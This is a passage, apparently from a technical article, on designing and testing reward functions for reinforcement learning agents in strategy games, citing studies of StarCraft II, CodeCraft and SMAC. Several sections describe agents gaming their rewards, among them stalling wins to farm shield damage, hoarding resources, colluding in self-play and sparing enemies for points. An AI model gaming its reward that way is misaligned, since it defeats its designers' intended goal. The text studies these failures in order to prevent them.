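Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested whether such a breakdown helps people who know nothing about AI. They built a small strategy game in which a tank must attack one of four objects each turn. The tank gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points for harming friends or taking damage. The agent trained for 30,000 games and learned a separate prediction for each of six types of reward.

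The 124 participants watched the agent make 14 decisions. Before each one, they said which object they expected it to attack. After each decision, one group saw only the action and its result. A second group also saw bars for the agent's six predictions, a third also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that most affected those predictions, and a fourth saw both the bars and the maps. At the end, the participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

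People who saw the reward bars wrote significantly better descriptions than those who didn't. The effect of saliency maps was weaker and fell short of the usual significance threshold. Only the group that saw both did significantly better than the group that saw neither. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) caution in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that researchers often use saliency maps to support explanations that nobody could disprove. They recommend treating the maps as a source of hypotheses to test.

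More explanation didn't reliably help people predict the agent's next move. On three of the 14 decisions, the group with both kinds of explanation predicted worst and the group with neither predicted best. Some participants complained that they had too much information to consider.

The reward bars revealed an error that wasn't visible in the agent's actions. The agent predicted large penalties for attacking friendly units, even when it was about to attack an enemy and almost never attacked friends. Anderson and colleagues traced this "paranoia" to the learning algorithm. During training, the agent sometimes acted at random and hit friends, and its predictions still included those accidents after the random actions had stopped. Only eight participants noticed the error, all of whom had seen the reward bars.

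In this case the scoring rules were sound and the predictions were wrong. A designer can look for similar errors by comparing the agent's prediction for each reward component with what it later receives. If the agent predicts penalties it never receives, it has learned poorly. If it correctly predicts a large reward for damage and gives up victories to get it, the problem is more likely the reward.

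### How well people find an agent's faults

Researchers at Oregon State University built a larger game, Tug of War, with the StarCraft II engine. Two players buy buildings that produce soldiers, who march along two lanes towards the enemy's bases. A player wins by destroying a base. If all the bases survive 40 rounds, the player who owns the weakest one loses.

The agent uses a learned model of the game to look two rounds ahead, and it receives a reward only for winning. It predicts its chance of winning separately for each way the match might end. An agent playing for the time limit would therefore show a high chance of winning on base health and a low chance of destroying a base. Splitting the prediction this way is useful even when there are no intermediate rewards.

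In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021) had five of the system's developers search for faults in 13 games the agent had lost. The developers spent about four hours studying replays and diagrams of the agent's predictions. Early rounds were unproductive because most actions seemed equally good. The developers did better when they looked just before a sudden drop in the predicted chance of winning, and at points where the predictions varied sharply between actions.

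Lam and colleagues found several impossible predictions. In one, a damaged base regained health, although damage in this game is permanent. In another, the enemy had soldiers of a type it had no building to produce. Changing the reward would have been the wrong fix for these errors. They recommend more training on situations the agent had rarely seen, such as those in which its own base was almost destroyed.

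People without AI training can find such faults too, but they miss most of them. In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) gave 65 experienced strategy-game players up to 40 minutes to examine each of two decisions, which together contained ten known bugs. All the players saw the same explanation of the agent's predictions, and about half also followed a version of the US Army's after-action review, which covers what should have happened, what did happen, why, and what to change.

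| Average per participant | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten bugs found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that identified a real bug | 18% | 12% |

The review group found each of the ten bugs more often, and on average, its members found about three times the share of bugs. The paper describes them as almost six times as likely to find any particular bug, but that figure is an odds ratio. They also spent more time on the task.

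Even with the review, participants missed about three quarters of the bugs. Khanna and colleagues had made the task easier in some ways, by choosing decisions that contained bugs, making the subtler ones more visible and telling participants that the agent would lose. But participants had limited time and no definition of a bug. All ten bugs were errors in the agent's predictions, so the results measure how well people recognise poor learning. An agent exploiting a bad reward may make accurate predictions and still play the wrong way, and a reviewer who checks only for impossible predictions would miss the problem.

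## Testing a reward function before training on it

A reward function is a rule for scoring events, so a designer can test it before training by applying it to any record of a match, including an invented one. Testing it by training an agent takes a lot of compute, and poor learning can make it hard to tell whether the reward is wrong. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that a bad reward can also look good if the training environment happens not to expose its mistakes.

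### Ranking a handful of matches

The designer writes down or records several matches that differ in obvious ways, ranks them by preference, and only then calculates the return of each. If ranking the matches by return gives a different order, the reward misranks at least one pair.

This example uses an invented game with a 30-minute limit, in which a unit takes four loads of minerals to produce and shields regenerate. The proposed reward is 0.5 for each load delivered, 1 for each unit produced, 0.05 for each point of damage dealt, 50 for a win and −50 for a loss. The table lists four matches from best to worst in the designer's opinion.

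| Match | Minutes | Loads | Units | Damage | Intermediate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick win | 5 | 40 | 10 | 300 | 45 |
| Slow win | 20 | 200 | 45 | 1,200 | 205 |
| Stalemate | 30 | 300 | 30 | 2,000 | 280 |
| Loss with a rich economy | 20 | 260 | 50 | 700 | 215 |

Once the designer adds the results, the stalemate comes first with 280 and the quick win last with 95. Even the loss earns 165.

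A larger reward for winning corrects some of this. If a win is worth W and a loss −W, the quick win scores W + 45 and the stalemate scores 280, so the quick win ranks higher only when W is above 235. No value of W ranks the quick win above the slow one, because both include W and the slow win earns 160 more in intermediate rewards. Discounting can reverse that order. The next table assumes one step per second and spreads the intermediate rewards evenly over each match.

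| Match | Win worth 50, no discounting | Win worth 240, no discounting | Win worth 240, γ = 0.999 | Win worth 240, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick win | 95 | 285 | 217 | 26.0 |
| Slow win | 255 | 445 | 192 | 17.1 |
| Stalemate | 280 | 280 | 130 | 15.6 |
| Loss with a rich economy | 165 | −25 | 53 | 17.9 |

The reward function ranks the matches correctly at a discount factor of γ = 0.999, but not at γ = 0.99. At the lower value, the result of a 20-minute match has almost no weight, and the loss scores higher than the slow win because the loser mined more. The designer therefore has to test the reward with the discount factor that the agent will train with.

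### Putting a number on the agreement

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this comparison into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}.$$

P is the number of pairs of matches that appear in the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's ranking, and Q is the number that appear in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

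Four matches make six pairs. With a win worth 50 and no discounting, the invented reward orders two pairs correctly and four incorrectly, so it scores (2 − 4)/6, or −0.33. Raising the win reward to 240 increases the score to 0.67, and adding a discount factor of 0.999 increases it to 1. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead, the score falls to 0.33. The plain win/loss reward, without discounting, ties the two wins and orders the other five pairs correctly, so it scores 5/√30, or about 0.91.

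The score ignores how serious an error is. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a self-driving car earns 10 for arriving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A car that arrives 90% of the time and crashes otherwise averages 4, so the reward ranks it above a parked car, although most people would rather leave it parked. One wrong pair out of six gives a score of 0.67, and the invented reward gets the same score for ranking a slow win above a quick one, which many designers wouldn't mind. Checking the wrong pairs as well as the score helps show how serious the errors are.

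Potential-based shaping and multiplying the reward by a positive number don't affect the coefficient, provided the matches in each pair start on the same map with the same starting positions. The proof assumes trajectories that never end. In games that do end, the potential has to be zero at the finish, and adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the ranking, because longer matches collect it more often.

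To test whether the coefficient helps people choose reward functions, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to compare pairs of them for a small grid game about eating and drinking. Everyone could see a ranking of 12 trajectories. Participants chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. They also rated the work as less demanding with the coefficient (1.96 against 3.19 on a seven-point scale). They took about half as long, but this difference wasn't statistically significant and leaves out the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories. The researchers generated the ranking from the game's true score, so the results show how well the coefficient works when the ranking has no errors.

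*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, harder test. Eleven practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. Agents trained on the final rewards of the six people who saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the five who didn't. The groups were tiny, however. With five people, a mean of 0.20 and a standard error of 0.20 imply that one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. The coefficient also saved little work, since people adjusted the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

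In the grid game, a few trajectories were often enough. Scores from 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200, rising to 0.93 with 25 trajectories. A strategy game has far more ways to play, so 12 trajectories may not be enough.

### Risk, loopholes and double payment

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) also compares preference orders, as one of eight sanity checks it applies to published rewards for self-driving cars. Of the nine rewards the researchers could evaluate this way, seven gave a higher return to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked.

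Another check measures how much risk a reward tolerates. The designer picks a safe outcome B, a gamble's good outcome C and its bad outcome A, and solves for the probability p at which the gamble and the safe outcome are worth the same:

$$G(B) = p\,G(C) + (1-p)\,G(A).$$

None of the nine driving rewards demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. The most cautious one would approve of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

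In the invented strategy game, the stalemate is the safe outcome, and an attack leads to either the slow win or the loss. With a win worth 240 and γ = 0.999, the equation is 130 = 192p + 53(1 − p), which gives p ≈ 0.55, so the agent gains from attacking only if it expects to win more than about 55% of the time. A designer who considers a draw as bad as a loss would want the agent to attack no matter how poor its chances, and should change the reward. With a win worth 50 and no discounting, no probability solves the equation, because the stalemate earns more than the slow win.

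To look for loopholes, Knox and colleagues suggest taking a trajectory that contains unwanted behaviour, editing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and comparing the returns. They have in mind behaviour that a trained agent has already shown, but a designer can also invent it. Suppose the agent could win the quick match at minute five, but first spends 30 seconds removing 250 points of regrown shields from five Zealots. Winning immediately would return 240, while the delayed win returns (12.5 + 240) × 0.999³⁰, or about 245. Editing out the delay therefore lowers the return, even though the same reward function had just ranked all four matches correctly.

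The designer can also check the list of rewarded outcomes for missing and redundant attributes. A missing attribute is an outcome the designer cares about but the reward omits. For example, a reward based on the Blizzard score omits victory. Redundant attributes count the same outcome twice. The invented reward gives 0.5 for each load of minerals and another 1 for a unit, which takes four loads to build. Each load spent on a unit therefore adds 0.75 in total, which the designer may not have intended.

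*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a method in which the designer lists objectives and keeps asking why each matters until only fundamental ones remain. A strategy-game designer who does this soon ends up back at the win/loss reward. The framework lets designers measure the causes of an outcome instead of the outcome itself, but only if they measure all the causes. The opponent's decisions are among the causes of victory, so under this rule no combination of the agent's own minerals and units can replace winning as the measure.

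Shi and Knox then set the weights by asking a person to choose between invented trajectories. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights, just as preferring the quick win to the stalemate ruled out any W up to 235.

The remaining checks cover reward shaping without a safety guarantee, incomplete descriptions of the task, and tuning a reward by trial and error. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward until their agent behaved well. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and training length used to tune it.

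### Looking for cycles that pay

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, which uses human preferences to correct rewards, attribute many cases of reward hacking to people misjudging how small rewards add up. A designer can do the addition in advance:

1. List every payment in the reward function.
2. For each one, work out whether the agent can collect it again, and what eventually stops it. Look for anything that regrows, reappears or can be rebuilt.
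3. Estimate the most a strong agent could collect in a fixed period of n steps.
4. Add up the payments that it could collect at the same time.
5. Compare the total with the cost of postponing a win by n steps, which is W(1 − γⁿ).

If a win is worth 240 and γ = 0.999, postponing it by 30 seconds reduces its discounted value by 240 × (1 − 0.999³⁰), or about 7.1. The rates in this table are also invented.

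| Payment | What stops it | Most in 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per load of minerals | The map runs out of minerals | 12 loads, worth 6 |
| 1 per unit | The player runs out of minerals | 3 units, worth 3 |
| 0.05 per point of damage | Only the time limit, because shields regrow | 250 points, worth 12.5 |

Mining alone doesn't earn enough to justify delaying the win, but mining and spending the minerals on units does, earning 9. Dealing damage also earns enough by itself. An agent that mined, bought units and dealt damage would collect 21.5, and W would have to be a little over 700 to make winning immediately the better choice. Instead of raising W, the designer could deduct reward as shields regrow, as one of SMAC's settings does, and the damage cycle would then earn nothing.

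Raising the discount factor gives a distant result more weight, but it also means the agent loses less reward by waiting. At 0.9999, postponing the win by 30 seconds reduces its discounted value by only 0.7, which is less than the reward from even slow mining. Without discounting, the agent gains by delaying whenever it can collect a repeatable reward and still win later.

Comparing totals over a whole match catches the more serious case, in which the agent gives up the win. If the agent could win at minute five but instead removes the five shields every 30 seconds until time runs out, its discounted return is about 275, even if it never mines again, compared with 217 for the quick win.

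### Measuring the distance between two rewards

The designer has to think of the matches and cycles to test. Several research groups have instead tried to compare two reward functions across the whole game. Two reward functions can look different and still lead to the same best play, so the comparison first has to remove differences that don't change the best play.

Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It replaces each reward R by a standard version:

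$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn at random. Any potential-based shaping added to R cancels between the first term and the other three. The program then samples many transitions, calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard versions, and returns the distance √((1 − ρ)/2). Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the correlation. Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones about 0.71, and opposite ones 1.

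If the EPIC distance between two rewards is small, an agent that plays optimally for one can lose only a limited amount under the other. This limit holds only if the sample covers the transitions that the best policies produce. It is also loose, because it contains the factor 16/(1 − γ), which is 1,600 at γ = 0.99.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) offers a stronger guarantee with a family of distances that also ignore how a reward is divided among the possible results of an action. For example, if every attack hits half the time, a reward of 1 per attack has the same expected value as a reward of 2 per hit, so STARC treats them as equivalent. A STARC distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies the same way. Otherwise, it gives upper and lower limits on the worst possible loss, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst returns. EPIC lacks the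 lower limit, so its distance can be above zero even when two rewards rank all policies the same way.

In small random environments with 32 states, STARC distances also correlated more strongly with the actual loss than EPIC distances did (0.86 compared with 0.78). In larger environments the distances have to be estimated, and the estimates can be poor. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of itself was 0.90, although the true distance was 0. The estimates still put four altered rewards in the expected order, so they may be more useful for comparing candidate rewards than for approving one.

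Both methods need a second reward function that expresses the real goal. Nobody can write one down for driving or household robots, which is why Muslimani and colleagues relied on human rankings. In a strategy game, the win/loss reward can usually serve as the second function.

This reward is hard to sample, however, because only the last transition of a match carries a result. A sample without finished matches contains only zeros, which leaves the correlation undefined. EPIC's standard version also pairs states at random, so in a strategy game some pairs would jump from an untouched enemy base to a ruined one. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that learned rewards give inaccurate values for such pairs because the pairs lie outside their training data.

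Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show how few pairs of states are realistic transitions. A 10×10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400. Their distance, SRRD, works better with sparse samples. On StarCraft II battles, it identified which agent had produced a set of game-score rewards 76.5% of the time, compared with 67.4% for EPIC. They suggest using such distances to screen rewards before training, but identifying agents is a different task, so the result doesn't show that SRRD would detect a harmful reward.

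STARC avoids random pairs by using the expected return of a fixed policy. That policy can be a scripted bot, which needs no training, but a program must still learn to predict the bot's returns. Nyanhongo and colleagues consider this too demanding for a quick check. The theory also covers only a single agent. It applies to a match against a fixed opponent, because the opponent counts as part of the environment, but Skalse and colleagues leave games with several learning agents for future work.

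### Matches nobody wrote down

With a win worth 240 and γ = 0.999, the invented reward scored a perfect 1 on four matches. If the designer adds the match in which the agent farms shields until the time limit, and ranks it equal to the other stalemate, the score drops to 0.53. Muslimani and colleagues warn that a narrow set of trajectories can miss errors that appear elsewhere, and advise choosing different kinds. They took theirs from partly trained agents, but scripted bots and human replays would also work.

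Some omissions are hard to avoid. To test for this failure in advance, the SMAC team would have had to imagine agents that won by leaving the zone where the training program controlled them. Studying the reward would not have suggested this, because the reward was just the result of the battle. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that checking by hand whether a reward encourages bad behaviour is impractical in a domain as complex as driving, and proposes starting with programs that generate critical scenarios automatically.

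A low-effort test for strategy games is to write one crude bot for each reward term: one that only mines, one that builds and demolishes, and one that wounds enemies and retreats. The designer can also run a few thousand matches of random play and watch those with the highest returns. Random play is weak, but it may find a loophole like the one in SMAC.

A reward can also pass every one of these tests and still be too hard to learn from, as the win/loss reward often is.

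## When a simpler reward does better, and when it does not

Researchers at Nanjing University found that a hand-designed reward worked better than a win/loss reward in one set of StarCraft II experiments, but found the opposite in a later set. Both sets used versions of the same agent, so comparing them may help explain when each reward works better.

### A StarCraft II agent with few choices

In *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-Length Game of StarCraft*, Pang, Liu and colleagues (2019) wanted to beat the game's built-in AI in full matches. Vinyals and colleagues' agents had never done this, even at the easiest of the AI's ten levels.

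Pang and colleagues first simplified the problem. A program searched expert replays for orders that players often give in a row, such as selecting a worker and telling it to construct a building. These sequences became "macro-actions", which cut the agent's choices from hundreds to dozens. Every eight seconds, a controller network chose between a sub-policy that ran the base and one that directed the army, and the chosen sub-policy then carried out one macro-action per second. Matches lasted at most 15 minutes, so the agent picked at most about 900 macro-actions per match and the controller made at most about 110 choices, compared with about 20,000 steps in a Dota 2 match.

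The agent also played on a small map, stayed in one base and built only two kinds of soldier. With the game this simplified, even random play sometimes won. *On Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft II* (Liu, Pang and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the paper, reports that choosing macro-actions at random won 3% of matches against level 7, the hardest level at which the AI doesn't cheat, while choosing among the original actions at random won none. The agent played 100 matches between updates, so it would win about three on average before its first update.

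### Three rewards compared

Pang and colleagues compared the win/loss reward, the Blizzard score (which counts only a player's own possessions) and a reward they designed. They based the third on the average number of each kind of unit and building at the end of the expert matches: 16 workers, 8 pylons, 5 gateways, 2 gas buildings, 2 cybernetics cores and an army of 40. The agent earned 1 for each addition that kept it below the experts' number and lost 1 for each addition after that. At the end it received 50 for a win or −50 for a loss, minus 10 for every minute the match lasted.

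The unit rewards are hard to farm. The agent loses a point when a soldier dies while the army is below 40, so it gains nothing by losing units and rebuilding them. In these experiments the discount factor was 1, so the unit rewards depended almost entirely on what the agent owned at the end. Their total could never exceed 73, the sum of the experts' numbers.

Without the unit rewards, the time penalty can rank a late win below an early loss. A win in minute 15 scores 50 − 150 = −100, while a loss in minute 4 scores −50 − 40 = −90. A late winner usually owns many more units than an early loser, so the unit rewards probably restore the right order in most matches. The penalty also discouraged stalling, because the agent lost 150 points for a draw at the time limit. It therefore had little reason to fly away and wait, as one of the agents in the 2017 experiments did.

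The win/loss reward did about as well as the hand-designed one against easy opponents, but relatively poorly against level 7. Pang and colleagues present the level 7 result as learning curves over 50 rounds of training, or about 5,000 matches. That is short for this agent, which they trained for 500 rounds when comparing network designs against the same opponent. A reward that is slow to learn from at first would look bad after 50 rounds even if it caught up later. Liu and colleagues ran the comparison only twice, for lack of time.

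The choice of army sub-policy may also have hurt results under the win/loss reward. In this comparison, a neural network chose where to attack, and it sometimes missed enemy buildings in odd corners of the map. The built-in AI would offer to surrender, but the software gave the agent no way to accept, so the match ended in a draw. Under the win/loss reward, a nearly complete victory earned 0, the same as a match in which nobody attacked.

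The Blizzard score did worse. Pang and colleagues plotted it against the win rate during training on level 2 and found that the two did not always rise together. While the agent was raising its score, it could miss its best chance to attack. Liu and colleagues report that selected statistics from the game's scoring system did work as rewards. The base sub-policy could learn from idle time and the total value of its units and buildings. The army sub-policy could learn from the value of the enemy units and buildings it destroyed, which gave it a reason to attack that the full score lacks.

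Small changes to a hand-designed reward can also change how the agent plays. When Liu and colleagues added 5 points for each Stalker, the agent learned to assemble a large group of them and attack all at once. That tactic beat level 2, but a rush with Zealots, the other kind of soldier, worked best against harder levels.

### Against opponents that cheat

At level 8 the built-in AI has extra vision, at level 9 it has extra resources, and at level 10 it has both. The 2019 agents trained only against weaker levels and faced these three only in tests. Liu and colleagues trained new agents against the cheating levels and rewarded them only for the match result. The table gives the percentage of matches won.

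| Agent | Reward in training | Level 7 | Level 8 | Level 9 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, scripted attack | Hand-designed | 78 | 70 | 73 | 60 |
| Two layers, attack network | Hand-designed | 66 | 56 | 52 | 41 |
| Two layers, both combined | Hand-designed | 93 | 74 | 71 | 43 |
| Three layers | Win/loss | – | 79 | 87 | 86 |
| Three layers, revised | Win/loss | – | 96 | 97 | 94 |

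The reward alone does not explain the rise from 43% to 94% at level 10, because much else changed. Liu and colleagues split the base sub-policy into one network for buildings and another for producing units, which added the third layer. They trained from scratch instead of starting from the level-7 agent, and they trained against the cheating opponents, which the earlier agents had never done. The reward did not change in the last step, from 86% to 94%, which came from letting the army sub-policy order new soldiers and from better settings, including 1,000 matches per update.

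The only direct evidence about the reward is a remark by Liu and colleagues that the third layer and the win/loss reward were both important, and that using only one of them gave worse results than before. They give no win rates to support this. If the remark is right, the win/loss reward helped only when combined with the new architecture.

A reward based on the match result could have helped. Liu and colleagues describe training against the cheating levels as unstable, because the sub-policies affect each other and the opponent AI picks its strategies at random. Under the hand-designed reward, each sub-policy has its own intermediate rewards, so one can raise its score while making another's job harder, whereas all of them share the same match result. The experts' unit numbers may also have been unsuitable for the cheating levels, because they came from matches against levels 1 to 3. An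 army that suits a weak opponent may not suit one with extra resources.

The win/loss reward was slower at first. The first three-layer agent reached its 86% win rate at level 10 after 636 rounds, or 42 to 85 hours at the usual four to eight minutes per round. Liu and colleagues saved a copy of the agent only when it set a new record, because its win rate swung so much. Such a record tends to overstate the true win rate. With 100 matches per round, an agent that truly wins 80% will quite often score 84% or more by chance, and it has many chances to do so over several hundred rounds.

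The best of these agents relied on the Zealot rush, and Liu and colleagues expect it to struggle against an opponent that knows the tactic and prepares for it.

Liu and colleagues also built a scaled-down copy of AlphaStar and trained it on the same machine, which shows how much the macro-actions mattered. The copy chose among 564 low-level actions. Before training, it hardly ever received a positive reward, so they first had it imitate 90 replays, after which it won 15% of matches against level 1. Reinforcement learning with the win/loss reward then improved its results, but after three days they were still far below those of the agent with macro-actions.

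| Opponent | Scaled-down AlphaStar | Agent with macro-actions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 74% | 100% |
| Level 2 | 51% | 100% |
| Level 3 | 8% | 99% |
| Level 7 | 0% | 93% |

Liu and colleagues list the win/loss reward for both agents, but the figures for the agent with macro-actions are identical to those of the 2019 agent, which learned from the hand-designed reward. The table may therefore overstate what its two agents have in common. The left-hand column still shows that a faithful reward, a head start from replays and three days of training were not enough to win a single game against level 7, where choosing macro-actions at random wins 3% of games.

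### CodeCraft and the share of army value

In CodeCraft, the small game with drones, the comparison went the other way. *Mastering Real-Time Strategy Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that rewarding only wins works, but that a reward for gaining ground on the opponent produces more capable agents. The program first calculates a score for each player by adding up the cost of the player's drones, adjusted for damage:

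$$S=\sum_{d}\text{cost}(d)\left(1+\frac{\text{hitpoints}(d)}{\text{maximum hitpoints}(d)}\right).$$

It then turns the two scores into a number between −1 and 1:

$$\Phi=\frac{2\,S_{\text{self}}}{S_{\text{self}}+S_{\text{opponent}}}-1.$$

At each step the agent receives the change in Φ, plus 2 if it wins by eliminating the enemy. Both players start with the same drone or drones, so Φ begins at 0. It ends at 1 if the agent has destroyed everything the enemy had, and at −1 if the agent has lost everything. Without discounting, a win is therefore worth 3 and a loss −1.

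Because Φ is a share, the agent is rewarded both for building drones and for destroying enemy ones, and the relative size of the two rewards changes as it pulls ahead. The next table shows both rewards, assuming undamaged fleets and a drone that costs 15.

| Value of own fleet | Value of enemy fleet | Build a drone | Destroy an enemy drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | +0.070 | +0.081 |
| 300 | 100 | +0.018 | +0.058 |

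An agent with three times the enemy's army gets about three times as much reward for destroying a drone as for building one. In µRTS, by contrast, the reward that Huang and colleagues used gives 4 points for every combat unit the agent builds, however many it already has.

The agent also can't profit from damaging the same shield twice. A shield in CodeCraft adds seven hitpoints that slowly regenerate. Damage to an enemy shield raises Φ, and regrowth lowers it again. This is almost potential-based shaping, except that the factor γ is missing:

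$$\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)=\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big]+(1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s').$$

The part in square brackets is the potential-based reward. The rest is a small reward for being ahead, at most 0.001 per step with Winter's discount factor of 0.999. An agent that can win now never gains by staying ahead and delaying the win, although in SMAC and µRTS it often does. The discounted changes in Φ from any position add up to at most 1 − Φ, even if the match never ends, while winning immediately earns exactly 1 − Φ plus the bonus of 2.

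The potential isn't zero at the end of the match, which normally distorts the ranking of policies. When a match ends in elimination, though, the leftover potential is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, so it agrees with the result. If the match instead reaches the time limit, an agent with 90% of the total value keeps a reward of 0.8 without having won. Even so, without discounting, an attack that wins at least half the time always beats holding a lead until time runs out. An agent that attacks, wins a share p of its matches and loses the rest averages 3p − (1 − p), or 4p − 1. This is at least 1 when p is at least 0.5, and an unfinished match always gives less than 1.

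To test how much the changes in Φ contributed, Winter ran training eight times with the full reward and eight times with only +2 for a win. Each agent trained on 125 million samples and then played about 3,000 games against two scripted bots and two earlier agents. The win-only agents ended up weaker, as the article's learning curves show.

The score in these tests was Φ at the end of the game, which gave the agents trained on Φ at most a small advantage, because most games ended in elimination, where the score is 1 or −1. A more serious bias is that Winter had tuned the training settings for the full reward and lacked the computing power to retune them for each variant. At six decisions per second and γ = 0.999, a win at the end of a five-minute game is worth only 17% of its full value at the start, so a win-only agent might have learned better with a higher γ.

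The win-only agents also had a lot of help. They trained by self-play, starting on tiny maps where even random movement brought drones into contact. The program adjusted the price of each part to make neglected types of drone cheaper, so the agents tried every type. During training, the network that predicted returns could see the whole map. The experiment shows that a win-only reward can work with this help, but gives little evidence about how well it would work without it.

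### Shaped rewards that failed in the same game

Other intermediate rewards worked less well for Winter. *Conjuring a CodeCraft Mind* (2021), a history of the project in the style of a fantasy epic, describes an early task in which the agent earned a reward for each drone it built. Up to 10,000 steps could pass before it succeeded once. Winter then gave partial credit for crystals, the game's resource, and the drones hoarded them. This happened because building a drone used up crystals and lowered the score immediately, and the reward for the new drone came too late to make up for the loss.

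As an invented example, suppose building a drone uses crystals worth 0.5 in credit and earns the agent a reward of 1 when the drone appears 100 steps later. At γ = 0.99, that future reward is worth 0.37 now, so the agent does better by keeping the crystals. At γ = 0.999, it is worth 0.90, so the agent does better by building the drone. Winter solved this by dropping the credit for crystals and raising γ, which left the agent with only the reward for building drones.

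In a later task, the agent had to destroy a single opponent. Before finishing the game, it used small crystals that were on the map by accident to build more drones and raise its score. Another elaborate reward led opposing players in self-play to collude in killing surplus drones.

Shaped rewards also failed to get the agents past a long plateau on the full-size map. Changing the game during training worked, and in this project it helped more than most attempts to improve the reward. Winter varied the strength of each side's starting drone, then the price of drone parts, and gradually enlarged the map. After these changes, an agent beat the scripted bot Replicator in one game out of four, and later agents beat it in 90% to 98% of games.

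Winter still generally favors intermediate rewards. *My Reinforcement Learning Learnings*, a practical guide based on the same project, calls rewarding only the final outcome elegant but says denser rewards are often much more effective. It cites OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, whose developers used shaping although they had far more computing power than Winter or the group in Nanjing, so computing power alone evidently doesn't make rewarding only the outcome the obvious choice.

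### A perfect score and a zero in SMAC

*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a training method, MA-Trace. Agents trained with it on rewards for intermediate events won at least 78% of their matches in 13 of the 14 small battles in the SMAC benchmark. In the remaining battle, three Stalkers against five Zealots, they won none. They had learned that keeping the Zealots alive earned more reward than killing them.

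| Battle | MA-Trace | MAPPO | IPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Stalkers against five Zealots | 0% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| MMM2, one of the harder battles | 98% | 90% | 87% | 87% |
| 27 marines against 30 | 99% | 94% | 69% | 39% |

These figures are median win rates, taken over ten training runs for MA-Trace. In the Zealot battle, the middle half of those runs also won nothing, so bad luck in a few runs does not explain the failure. MA-Trace was also a capable learner, since it did better than the other three methods in the two other battles shown. A designer who had tried only QMIX in the Zealot battle would have seen a 98% win rate and had no reason to suspect the reward.

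Rewarding only wins would remove the incentive to spare the Zealots, but the same paper describes such a reward as prohibitively hard to learn from in most SMAC battles. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on a compromise, which it calls a sparse reward: 200 for a win, 10 for each enemy killed and −5 for each friendly unit lost. It gives no reward for damage, so agents gain nothing by sparing a Zealot. In the Zealot battle, a team that kills four enemies before losing all three Stalkers gets 25, while a team that wins without losses gets 250.

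Calling this reward "sparse" is misleading, however, because rewarding every kill gives the agents several signals per battle. Success with it is therefore not evidence that agents can learn SMAC from victories alone. Wu and colleagues still thought learning from this reward was hard enough to add another for acting in line with human knowledge, such as moving a badly damaged unit away.

### Wins from the result alone

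The game developer Nordeus trained an agent for its own real-time game, Heroic – Magic Duel, by self-play within a group of agents. The only reward was +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The agent won over 50% of its matches against a top human player and over 60% against the game's existing AI. Each match is a single battle between two players, much shorter than a full game of StarCraft II, in which players also build an economy. A win/loss reward can therefore be enough to train a strong agent for such a game, though a shaped reward might have done as well or better.

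Competitions are harder to interpret because they rank whole programs. In a benchmark without limits on computing time, Goodfriend's µRTS agent regularly defeated the two previous competition winners, but those programs differed from it in far more than the reward. To compare rewards this way, one would have to enter two agents that differed only in their reward.

### When to start with the direct reward

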